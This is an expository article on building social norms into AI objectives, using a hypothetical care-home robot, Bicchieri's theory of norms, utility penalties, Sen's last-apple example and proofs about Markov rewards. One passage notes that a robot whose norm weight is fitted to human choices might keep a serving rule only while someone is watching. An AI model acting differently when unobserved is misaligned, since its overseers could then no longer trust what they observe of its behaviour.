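# Specifying AI objectives that respect local social norms

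## What a social norm is and what an AI objective is

Social norms are a group's mostly unwritten rules about what its members may, must and must not do, such as who speaks first in a meeting, whether guests take off their shoes and how loudly people talk on a train. They vary between countries and can vary between two offices on the same street. An AI system's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to pursue. A system usually has a single objective but is used in many places whose norms its makers have never encountered. Attempts to fit such an objective to local norms draw on the philosophy of action, game theory, law and machine learning.

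In a hypothetical example, the same model of care robot serves lunch in two homes for old people. In Home A, residents eat in the order they reached the dining room. In Home B, they eat in order of age, eldest first. Nobody has written down either rule, and the company that trained the robot doesn't know them. In either home, serving whoever is nearest takes 10 minutes, serving by arrival takes 14, and serving by age takes 16. A robot trained only for speed will therefore serve whoever is nearest and break the rule in both homes. A robot that follows Home A's rule in Home B will take four minutes longer than that and still break Home B's rule.

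### When a rule is a social norm

The serving order in Home A might be a norm, or it might just be what usually happens there. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), offers an influential way to tell the difference. A behavioural rule for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows the rule, knows that it applies to such situations, and has a conditional preference for conforming. That preference depends on believing that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect one to conform (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that those others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

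So a resident of Home A who would happily walk straight to the hatch waits her turn, because she sees the others wait and believes they expect her to. If she stopped believing that they wait, or that they expect her to, she would walk straight to the hatch.

Because a norm rests on people's expectations, it can exist while nobody is seen to follow it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They still held the norm of returning favours, but avoided situations in which it would apply. A norm can also survive without anyone liking it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, stresses that normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and predicts that they will usually outweigh a person's own opinion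 when the two conflict. Even if every resident of Home B privately thinks the age order silly, the eldest eats first as long as each supposes that the others approve of it.

The definition also makes every norm relative to a population, which may be a nation or a few people. A local norm is one that holds in one community or setting and not in others. The norm can cover what the robot does even if the robot is not a member of the community with its own preferences about queues. Bicchieri notes that one group often imposes a norm on another, in which case the expectations concern only the people the norm targets. By extension, the residents' expectations apply to whoever carries the plates, whether a person or a machine.

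Definitions differ on how much social norms depend on punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically appearing as regularities in behaviour that social sanctions maintain. Bicchieri gives sanctions a smaller role. In her account, some people conform because they fear gossip or hope for approval, but others find the expectation reasonable and would conform unwatched. A working definition can cover both views if it treats a social norm as a shared standard of permitted and forbidden behaviour that a group upholds through its members' expectations and through sanctions. A sanction is any response that penalises a violation, from exclusion to a frown, such as an old man's sour look when the robot passes him by.

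In the 2006 account, groups need social norms for situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain, which game theorists call mixed-motive games. Lunch is a mild example. Each resident would like to eat first, but if they all push, lunch is unpleasant for everyone. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to wait or push. A selfish player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as pushing while the other waits, both waiting, both pushing, and waiting while the other pushes. Each player does better by pushing whatever the other does, so both push and end up with their third choice.

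Someone who follows a norm of waiting, and whose expectations are met, ranks the outcomes differently. They most prefer that both people wait, then that both push, then that they push past someone who waits, and last that they are pushed past. An appendix to the book writes this idea as a utility function. Each player's best reply is now to do what the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, and what the players expect of each other determines which one occurs. Each lunch at which people wait then confirms the expectations that led them to wait.

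This explanation does not fit every norm. Bicchieri herself says that honour killing did not arise from such a dilemma. It seems to provide no collective good, and families carry it out under threat of ridicule and ostracism. Home B's rule is far more benign, but it too may have more to do with status than with keeping order, since going in order of arrival would prevent pushing just as well and take two minutes less.

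### Habits, conventions, laws and moral principles

Suppose that most residents of both homes put on a cardigan for lunch because the dining room is cold. A visitor would see a pattern as regular as the serving order. But it is a habit rather than a norm, since nobody wears a cardigan because the others do or would stop on learning that the others had stopped. *The Rules We Live By* makes the same point with winter coats in Pittsburgh. Observing behaviour therefore cannot by itself establish that a norm causes it. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because when people follow them there is no behaviour to see. People who move abroad learn not to stare at passers-by, or not to touch a stranger in conversation, by making the mistake first.

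Forks go to the left of the plate in both homes. Expectations do matter here, since whoever lays the table follows what everyone else does and would change sides if they did. This is a convention, which lacks the "ought" of a social norm. For Bicchieri, a convention needs only the expectation that others conform and a preference for conforming if they do. The philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 first defined conventions in game-theoretic terms, treated them as solutions to coordination problems that had at least one other workable solution. People follow a convention out of self-interest, and someone who breaks it alone mostly inconveniences herself. A robot that lays a fork on the right causes a moment's fumbling, but one that serves the youngest resident of Home B first slights the eldest, and others will mind on her behalf.

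The behaviour can be identical in the two cases because the difference lies in people's attitudes. Bicchieri compares an office's "dress-down Friday", which anyone may ignore, with the dress code of a Los Angeles gang, which signals loyalty and brings punishment for lapses. The arrival order could be a mere convention in another home, whose residents want some order but would not take offence at a different one.

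Laws are easier for a developer to handle than social norms. A legal rule is explicit, comes from the state, and specifies whom it binds and the penalty for breach. If a food-safety regulation sets a minimum serving temperature for meals, the company can read the regulation and build it in before the robot leaves the factory, but it has no written rule to consult for Home B's serving order.

Finally, commitment to a moral principle does not depend on what other people do. People have a good excuse for not queuing where nobody queues, but they cannot excuse withholding food from a confused and slow resident by saying that everybody else did it. Bicchieri admits that the line between moral principles and social norms may not be sharp, and a footnote in *The Grammar of Society* cites testimony from the concentration camps on how fragile even a commitment to human life can be. The same rule can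 also be a moral principle for one person and a social norm for another. A resident of Home B who would put the eldest first in any home, even if nobody else did, holds a moral principle about age. Her neighbour, who goes along because that is how lunch works here, follows a social norm. A robot employed in both homes ought to follow a moral principle in both, but a local norm only in the home where it holds.

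### What form an objective takes

The simplest objective to describe is a reward function that engineers write by hand, a formula that scores each thing the robot does. The lunch robot's formula might subtract one point for every minute until the last resident has a plate. Serving the nearest resident first then scores −10, serving in order of arrival scores −14, and serving the eldest first scores −16, whichever home the robot is in.

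Such a formula only scores the robot's actions, and the robot learns from the scores which ones to take. During training, often in simulation, it tries out actions, at first more or less at random, and the training program computes the reward after each one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy, which is the mapping from sensor readings to actions, so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely. The algorithm tries to increase the expected sum of rewards over the whole lunch, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], so it can favour a detour that lowers the reward at first but raises later rewards by more. If training goes well, the final policy is close to the one with the highest expected total, which under this formula means serving whoever is nearest. The residents' rule of serving the eldest first has no effect on training, because no term in the sum changes when she waits.

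Engineers can seldom write a formula for good service, or for a good answer to a question, and so they often let human judgements supply the numbers. Raters watch two recordings of a lunch, or read two answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to score what the raters picked above what they rejected, and the system then trains against those scores as it would against a hand-written formula. (A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function from what people do.)

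Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). The utility function U gives each outcome a number, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the highest expected number. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency.

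Only the difference in expected utility between two options matters. With β at 1, a lunch that raters prefer 73 per cent of the time scores about one point higher than the alternative. Suppose half the raters grew up with queues and half with deference to age, each votes accordingly, and nobody tells them which home they are watching. Arrival order and eldest-first then get equal votes and the same score. The pooled score omits the fact that each order is right in one home and wrong in the other, which the robot needed to choose correctly.

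Developers of large language models also write objectives in prose. Written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the document that Anthropic calls a constitution, describe how a system should behave. The developer can train the system on the text, for instance by having people or other models grade answers against it, or give the system the text as input while it works. An operator, the business or person that deploys the system in a particular setting, can add instructions. For example, the manager of Home B could type "eldest first". Prose can also refer to a rule without stating it. The instruction "Serve people in the order customary in the home" suits both homes, but the robot must find out what the custom is. In practice these forms of objective overlap, since a reward model can learn from grades given against a written text.

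### Thin and thick accounts of action

We must also choose how to describe an agent that acts on any of these objectives. A thin account contains only the agent's beliefs, its options and a utility function, and the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. The account leaves out why the options rank as they do, but it can still describe a wide range of behavior. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recall, theorems such as the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 show that a utility function can represent any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality. For example, a thin account can describe a robot that serves the eldest first in Home B by assigning that order the highest utility.

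A thick account also represents reasons, roles, social meanings or the norm itself. On this account, the robot gives a particular woman the first plate because she is the eldest and the eldest eats first in this house. If she moved to Home A, this reason would no longer apply.

The words "thin" and "thick" have been applied both to descriptions and to ethical concepts. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used them for descriptions in the 1960s. For example, "his eyelid contracted" is a thin description, and "he winked to an accomplice" is a thicker description of the same event. In 1973 the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description the aim of ethnography. In ethics, Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) called concepts such as cowardice and gratitude thick because applying them both describes and evaluates, whereas "good" and "right" convey little about what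 a thing is like.

Rational choice theory, which explains action as the pursuit of preferences, uses "thin" and "thick" differently. Its thin version assumes only that preferences are consistent, and its thick version adds a claim about what people want, typically money or power. By that usage, a theory that the robot pursues only speed would count as thick, whereas Ryle or Williams would have said roughly the opposite. Their sense is the one that bears on norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use it when they object that utility functions leave out the reasons and thick evaluative concepts that guide people's decisions.

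Bicchieri's theory doesn't fit neatly into either account. She offers it as a rational reconstruction and holds that a norm reduces to the beliefs and desires of the people who practise it, which seems thin. But those beliefs often include the belief that others think one *ought* to conform, and a ranking of outcomes alone can't express an "ought".

Three questions remain open for the lunch robot. The first is what form the norm should take in the objective: a term in the sum, a separate limit on permitted actions, an explicit reason, or a sentence in a document. The second is how the robot finds out that it is in a home where the eldest eats first, when nobody has written that down. The third is who decides. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) observed in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* at the end of 2025 that no software agent yet set its own goals without some overall goal from its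 developers. The company that develops the robot therefore makes the initial decision without having seen either dining room, although the manager, the staff and the residents could each claim a better right to say how lunch should go.

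## Norms as a term in the utility function

The lunch robot breaks the serving order in both homes because its score depends only on minutes. The smallest fix is to add a term to the formula that lowers the score when the robot breaks the order. The robot still maximises its score. Economists had already made the same change to their models of people.

Results from the ultimatum game are one reason to add a term for norms to the utility function. One player proposes how to split, say, $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the first would offer a cent and the second would take it. Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, reports that in the United States and several other countries the most common offers are 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and that people reject offers below 20 per cent about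 half the time. She still treats people as maximising utility, but adds to the utility function, which by default contains only a player's own money. She warns that a theorist who may add any term can explain any result, using envy when people reject an offer and altruism when they make a generous one. A useful term has to explain the results of many experiments and still be specific enough to be proved wrong.

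### Charging for the harm a violation does

Bicchieri's own term, from *The Grammar of Society*, charges a person for the harm that a violation causes. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate it as follows:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max_{s₋ⱼ ∈ L₋ⱼ} max_{m ≠ j} { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }

s is the combination of everybody's choices, and πᵢ(s) is person i's material payoff from it. Person j, who may be i, breaks the norm. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what j ought to do given what the others are doing, and L₋ⱼ is the set of situations in which the norm applies to j. The term in curly brackets is what another person m would have got if j had complied, minus what m actually gets, or zero if m gains from the violation. The two maxima select the largest such loss, and kᵢ ≥ 0 is i's sensitivity to the norm.

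Suppose two residents reach the hatch together. Lunch is worth 2 to each if both wait their turn and 1 to each if both push. If only one pushes, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. The norm is to wait if the other person waits. Pushing past a waiting neighbour lowers her payoff by 2, so the pusher's utility is 3 − 2k, and he does better to wait once k is above ½. If both push, the norm applies to neither and each gets 1 with no penalty. A neighbour who is pushed past ends up with −2k, because the formula also subtracts the penalty from the victim's utility. With k above 1, the four outcomes rank as they do for Bicchieri's norm-follower.

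The formula handles some norms badly because its penalty depends on material loss. If Home B also had a custom that the robot enters by the left-hand door, using the other door would take no time or food from anyone, so the penalty would be zero for any k. One could count the residents' annoyance as a loss, but someone would then have to put a number on it. *Fairness and Social Norms* (2022), a comment on *The Grammar of Society*, accepts the book's theory of norms but argues that it also needs a separate theory of fairness to explain the ultimatum results.

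In a version that Bicchieri and Sontuoso published in 2015, the penalty for breaking a norm applies only if the person believes that everyone else will follow some rule. An experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso summarise, supports a condition of this kind. Before dividing money with a stranger, people heard what earlier players had done, what those players thought one should do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, only the one about what others had done affected behaviour.

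### Measuring how appropriate an act is

In 2013 Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, proposed a different term:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ·N(a)

A person who does act a receives an amount of money π(a), which she values at V(π(a)). N(a) is the act's social appropriateness, a number from −1 to 1, and γ ≥ 0 is the weight she gives it. Because N depends on the act rather than its outcome, two acts that leave everyone with the same money can have different utilities.

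Krupka and Weber measured N beforehand, using different people from those whose behaviour it was meant to explain, which largely answers the worry that such a term could be chosen to fit the behaviour. Their 199 raters, in Pittsburgh and Michigan, read about a choice that somebody else faced and marked each option as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. A rater earned an extra $5 or $10 if her mark for one randomly drawn option matched the most common mark in her session, so she had a reason to report what she thought the others would put, whatever her own opinion. The form had no neutral option, because raters could have matched one another by all choosing it. The four marks became scores of −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, and N(a) is the average score for action a.

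The choice was a dictator game, in which one player divides money with a stranger who can't refuse. In the giving version the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the taking version each starts with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final splits, but the raters judged them differently:

| Final split (dictator, stranger) | N in the giving version | N in the taking version |
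|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

People disapprove of taking a little, and disapprove only somewhat more of taking everything. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that in the taking version, more dictators would split the money evenly, and more of the rest would leave the stranger nothing.

They then had 106 students, none of whom had seen the ratings, play the dictator game anonymously with real dollar bills. Leaving aside the nine who gave away more than half, 17 per cent split the money evenly in the giving version and 37 per cent in the taking version. Of those who kept more than half, 40 per cent left the stranger nothing in the giving version and 52 per cent in the taking version. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second comes from only 71 people.

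To estimate the weights, Krupka and Weber set V(π) = β·π and used the same exponential choice rule as Boltzmann rationality. They found β = 0.656 per dollar and γ = 1.858, so moving from a very inappropriate act (−1) to a very appropriate one (1) was worth 2γ/β, or $5.66. In the giving version, a dictator's utility is 5.07 from keeping everything and 4.90 from an even split. In the taking version, the utilities are 4.89 and 5.01, so the even split is now higher, although the money is identical. The model therefore predicts 0.84 even splits for every dictator who keeps everything in the giving version, and 1.13 in the taking version. The actual ratios were 0.50 and 1.13, so the model correctly predicted the direction of the change but overestimated the ratio in the giving version.

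Krupka and Weber had estimated the weights from these same choices, so they also tested them on experiments run by others. In one, dictators could leave with $10 before the game began, and the stranger never learned about the game. Raters scored leaving at −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping everything. Average sharing fell by about half when dictators could leave. The price of compliance, estimated from that experiment's own data, was $5.68. In another, with only $5 to divide, some dictators could also take $1 from the stranger. Raters then scored keeping the whole $5 at −0.26 instead of −0.75, an example of menu dependence, in which an option's rating depends on the other options available. Here the price was $2.67. The weights from the students' choices predicted the main changes in both experiments but overpredicted fairness at the lower stakes. Krupka and Weber expect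 that much higher stakes would need new weights too.

The ratings are fairly robust to how they are collected. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of collecting them from 751 Americans online, and taking scored worse than giving under all five. But almost half of the people who got the matching task misunderstood it at first. Asking people how socially appropriate each act was, without offering a bonus, gave ratings that fitted the 2013 choices slightly better. Huffman and colleagues are wary of recommending this for contested norms, where unpaid respondents may favour answers that sound respectable.

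### One measurement per community

A rater in the matching task wins by agreeing with the others in the session, so the ratings describe only that group. Krupka and Weber cite a study of tipping and punctuality in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. The groups can be much smaller than a nation. Another study they cite used the method inside a financial firm and found that advisers and their supervisors had different norms about how to treat clients.

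The company that makes the lunch robot could hold a session in each dining room. Serving the eldest first might then score 0.9 in Home B and −0.6 in Home A. The robot would need a separate table of ratings for each home, but could use the same formula in both.

Some residents may be too frail to fill in a form, and it would help if the staff could answer for them. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave much the same ratings for dictator games. That is encouraging, but the gap between the financial advisers and their supervisors suggests that it won't always work. The form also has to include "eldest first" as an option, and a company that has never heard of the custom may leave it out.

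### What the weight has to be

Reinforcement learning can make do with a much cruder term. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated community in which a newcomer has to work out an unstated rule, the newcomer's reward at each step is

R = R_task − λ·ω

where R_task is the reward for its own task, ω is 1 if the step draws a sanction and 0 if it doesn't, and λ > 0 is a penalty that the designers fix. This formula needs no measure of harm and no ratings. It would work for the left-hand door as well as for the serving order, provided that someone or something reports the violations.

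The lunch robot's utility can take the same form, minus the minutes lunch takes and minus k for each violation, with a lunch served in the wrong order counting as one violation. In Home A, serving whoever is nearest takes 10 minutes and breaks the norm, so it scores −10 − k. Serving by arrival takes 14 minutes and scores −14. The robot keeps the norm only if −14 exceeds −10 − k, so k must be above 4. In Home B, the customary order takes 16 minutes, so k must be above 6. With k set to 5, the robot would follow the norm in Home A but break it in Home B, slighting the eldest resident every day.

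The company could set k to 7 and satisfy both homes. But if a delivery of boxes blocks the aisle in Home A, serving by arrival takes 25 minutes, while serving whoever is nearest still takes 10. The robot then follows the rule only if k exceeds 15, so with k = 7 it drops it. That is a mistake if the residents care more about the queue than the soup. But they may think it silly to let the soup go cold for the sake of the queue, in which case the robot has done what they would have done. The company can't tell which is true from ordinary lunches, because every k above 4 produces the same behaviour in Home A on an ordinary day.

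The weight k is the number of minutes the robot must save, per violation, before it will break the norm. The right value differs between the homes and can change from day to day. It also depends on how violations are counted. If the robot counts one for each resident it passes over, and serving whoever is nearest passes over four residents in Home A, then a k just above 1 is enough to make it follow the norm on an ordinary day.

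Measured ratings don't remove this difficulty, because they show which order is appropriate but not how many minutes it is worth. Suppose that in each home the customary order scores 0.9 and serving whoever is nearest scores −0.9. If utility is γ times the rating minus the minutes taken, the customary order has higher utility only when γ exceeds 4/1.8 (about 2.2) in Home A and 6/1.8 (about 3.3) in Home B.

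A very large k avoids these calculations, but with k = 1,000 the robot would delay lunch for more than 16 hours rather than serve anyone out of turn. At that size, the weight effectively works as a constraint.

Alternatively, the preferences can vary with the context. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, do this for a simulated self-driving car. It usually prefers to stay in its lane at a solid line, but has a different preference when an emergency vehicle needs to get past. The lunch robot could likewise have a different k for days when the aisle is blocked. Someone would have to anticipate each such context, including blocked aisles, fire drills, birthdays and official visits.

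### Why put a price on a norm at all

People break norms when keeping them costs enough. In the giving version of the dictator game, 83 per cent of Krupka and Weber's raters called the even split very appropriate, yet only 8 of the 48 dictators who kept at least half the money chose it. A model in which people never break a norm would have been wrong about most of them. A model with one weight on money and another on norms fitted the choices of 359 people across three experiments fairly well, and the pooled estimate of the price they put on following the norm was $4.95.

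A developer can also estimate the norm's weight, k, from behaviour. If the staff of Home A keep the arrival order when it adds 4 minutes but give it up when it adds 15, their k is between 4 and 15 minutes, and days with intermediate delays would narrow the range. This only works if the developer wants the robot to care about the norm as much as the staff do, which may be less than they should. In an ultimatum game that Bicchieri and Alex Chavez ran, proposers could offer an even split, offer $8 for themselves and $2 for the other player, or let a coin decide between the two. Most players expected others to regard both the even split and the coin as fair. But when the other player couldn't tell a coin toss from a deliberate $8 and $2 split, proposers most often chose the deliberate $8 and $2. A robot with a weight fitted to such choices would keep the arrival order only while somebody was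 watching.

Once the terms and weights are set, standard learning algorithms can train on a reward with a penalty just as they would on one without. Similar scores can also help select the norms. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) rate acts from −1 to 1 by how praiseworthy they are in light of a given moral value, then use off-the-shelf optimisation software to find the set of norms that best fits a society's values.

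The formula can also include terms for things other than minutes and violations. If a diabetic resident of Home B needs to eat at once and is the youngest in the room, a robot whose utility function gives enough weight to her health will bring her the first plate, even though nobody wrote an exception to the age rule.

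## What a utility function cannot say about a norm

Under some norms, whether an option is acceptable depends on what else is on offer or on what the robot did earlier. The lunch robot's formula cannot represent these norms if it scores each option or each step separately, no matter how many terms are added. An older objection is that even a formula that gets every choice right misdescribes someone who acts on a norm.

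### The last apple

The standard example comes from the economist Amartya Sen's "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993). A dinner guest who can take either the last apple in the basket or nothing politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Call taking nothing x, taking the first apple y and taking the second apple z. She chooses x from the menu {x, y}, but y from {x, y, z}.

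Suppose a utility function u gives each of these options one number, and the guest always takes the option with the highest number. She chose x over y from the short menu, so u(x) > u(y). But she chose y from the long menu, which also included x, so u(y) > u(x) as well, and no numbers can satisfy both inequalities.

The guest's choices violate a condition known as α, which requires someone who picks an option from a menu to pick it again when other options are removed. She picks y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}. Krupka and Weber's raters showed the same menu dependence when they judged keeping $5 less harshly if taking another dollar was also possible.

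Some menu dependence has nothing to do with norms. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine, because he learns something about the house from the longer menu. A utility function can easily represent this choice, since tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different prospect from the tea he had in mind. The dinner guest's case is different because a second apple gives the guest no new information about the first.

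Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, traced some of these patterns to the act of choosing. People may care how a choice comes about and who makes it. The guest might eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate. Similarly, if the residents of Home A never help themselves to the last slice of cake but the staff may hand it to someone, whether the lunch robot may bring that slice to the table depends on whether it counts as a member of staff or as a tool the resident is using to take it.

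### A ranking and a list of forbidden choices

We can explain the guest's choice by keeping her ranking unchanged and treating the norm as a separate constraint. Sen described a person who first narrows the menu to the options she permits herself and then picks the best of those. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, developed this idea into a full theory. They represent a norm as a set N of pairs (S, w), each meaning that one may not choose w from menu S. N must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. A choice is rational if the norm permits it and the person ranks it at least as high as every other permitted option.

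For the guest, N contains a single pair, ({x, y}, y), which forbids choosing y from the short menu. Only x is permitted there, so choosing it doesn't show how she ranks it against an apple. Everything on the long menu is permitted, so choosing y shows that she ranks it at least as high as x and z. A single ranking that places taking an apple above taking nothing explains both choices.

Bossert and Suzumura also prove exactly when such a ranking exists. Roughly, a person must choose a permitted option from a menu if her other choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks it at least as high as every other permitted option there. This test takes N as given. If an observer could make up N after seeing the choices, he could forbid whatever the person didn't choose, and any behaviour would pass. The evidence for N therefore has to come from a source other than those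 choices, such as asking the people who uphold the norm.

N also grows quickly when written as a list. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus and 5,120 pairs of a menu and a dish on it, and the norm could forbid any of these pairs as long as each menu keeps at least one permitted dish. A general rule is much shorter but easy to get wrong. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier formalised the guest's manners as taking her second choice unless several options tie for first. Bossert and Suzumura object that when the basket holds one apple and one orange, this rule makes a guest who prefers apples take the orange. That isn't obviously polite, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

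### Redescribing the options

A defender of utility functions can reply that Sen described the options badly, because taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of several. If taking the last apple has a utility of 0, taking nothing has 1 and taking one of several has 2, the guest maximises utility on both menus.

Philosophers call the general form of this move consequentialising. James Dreier argued in 1993 that every kind of moral theory can be represented as a requirement to bring about the best outcome, provided that the ranking of outcomes may differ from person to person. Douglas Portmore later gave a method, which is to build into the ranking whatever makes acts right or wrong according to the theory. Sen did not object to maximisation in this broad sense, and argued in his 1997 article that it can accommodate the guest if what she ranks includes the act of choosing.

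It is hard to know how much context an option's description should include. If every description includes the menu the option came from, we can assign a utility of 1 to each option the person chose from its menu and 0 to the rest. Whatever she chose, she maximised this function. It fits a guest who takes an apple only when it is the last one just as well as it fits a polite guest. Nobody can violate α, because no option appears on more than one menu. The function also can't help a guest decide whether to take the apple, because its values depend on what she chooses.

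In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. By this rule, "the last apple" is a separate outcome, but "an apple on a Tuesday" isn't. We can apply the rule only because we already know that leaving something for others is a reason and that the day of the week isn't. The utility function records a judgement that someone made by thinking about the norm.

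A designer has to make this judgement before the robot encounters the menu. Suppose the robot fetches second helpings in Home A, where its taking food counts as the resident taking it. If its reward function receives only the kind of dish, a slice of cake scores the same whether one slice is left or six. No choice of weights will then make the robot follow the custom, for the same reason that no u fitted the guest's choices. If the function also receives the number of slices left, a single penalty for taking the last one is enough.

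Adding every feature that might matter isn't practical. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish more than a million situations, and each needs its own score unless the designer knows which features matter and how they combine. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a utility function can't represent the justification behind a ranking unless the state space becomes impractically large.

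Learned reward models ease the problem somewhat. If a model learns from video, the number of slices is already in its input, so nobody has to list it as a feature. But the training data must still include lunches with different numbers of slices, judged by raters who know the custom.

### The two corridors

Norms about sequences of actions pose a similar difficulty. In standard reinforcement learning the reward is Markov, which means that it depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task, namely a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of paths through the environment. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is to move always in the same direction on a grid,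 whichever direction that is.

A care home robot provides a smaller example with the same structure as the one in the paper's proof. The robot always passes through two corridors, one after the other, on its way to the dining room. It may keep left in both or right in both, but it may not switch sides, because residents with walking frames need to know where to expect it.

Let r₁(L) and r₁(R) be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and r₂(L) and r₂(R) those in the second. The number γ, above 0 and at most 1, discounts the later reward. The four policies score:

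V(LL) = r₁(L) + γ·r₂(L)

V(RR) = r₁(R) + γ·r₂(R)

V(LR) = r₁(L) + γ·r₂(R)

V(RL) = r₁(R) + γ·r₂(L)

The first two scores contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL). Suppose both uniform policies get the maximum score, M. The mixed policies' scores then add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so both equal M and the robot loses nothing by switching sides. Even if the uniform policies score differently from each other, they can't each beat both mixed policies, because their scores would then have a larger sum.

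The company could avoid the problem by choosing a side. If the robot gets one point for each corridor where it keeps left, left-left scores 2, the mixed policies score 1 and right-right scores 0. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. So the company can still build a robot that keeps left everywhere, despite the proof. The proof matters when the norm leaves a choice open, such as "pick a side and stay on it".

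Norms of that sort may not be rare. For each setting they tried, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they warn that this trend may depend on the environments they chose. Their check is a linear program that either returns a suitable reward function or shows that none exists, so a designer with a small and fully known environment can find out in advance whether a Markov reward can express a given norm.

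### What memory costs

The robot's reward can't depend on which side it took earlier because its state doesn't include that fact, but the designer can add it. The second corridor then becomes two states, "came on the left" and "came on the right", and the designer can give one point for staying on the same side. Left-left and right-right now score γ, while the mixed policies score 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same point about the example from Abel and colleagues, citing a simple way of constructing states that resolves it.

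*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that this repair works in general for objectives that a monitor tracks using its own memory. A policy that uses only the current state and the monitor's memory can do as well as one that uses the whole history. This makes the problem larger, since the new states are all the combinations of a memory state and an original state.

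The number of situations the robot has to learn about depends on what it has to remember. With ten corridors instead of two, a robot that remembered every turn would have 1,023 different situations to learn about. Because of this kind of growth, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. But for this norm, the robot only has to remember whether it has so far kept left, kept right or switched, which makes 27 combinations of corridor and memory.

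A reward machine does this bookkeeping with a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express a two-state ranking, like that of the corridors, which Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic can also express this ranking, through formulas such as "never switch sides". But when the environment and the policies are deterministic, such a formula only sorts policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank one switch above five.

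Reward machines typically can't count, as *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out in proposing a richer language with built-in memory. A norm of returning every favour needs a running tally, which may outgrow any number of memory states fixed in advance. Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards, so they can't represent noisy ones, such as those that would come from residents who frown at some violations and let others pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces a version that can.

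The machine also needs information about what is happening. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes a labelling function in its formal set-up, which marks each step with the events from a fixed list that occurred in it. If the agent can see the machine's state perfectly, it faces an ordinary Markov problem. For the corridors, the list must include which side the robot is on. So, as with the slices of cake, the designer has to know what matters to the residents before writing the objective.

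Chatbots already have some of this memory because their input normally includes the conversation so far. A reward model that is given the whole conversation can score an answer lower if it contradicts an earlier one.

### Priorities, fair shares and locked doors

Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. By that standard, a single Markov reward over the same states can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum.

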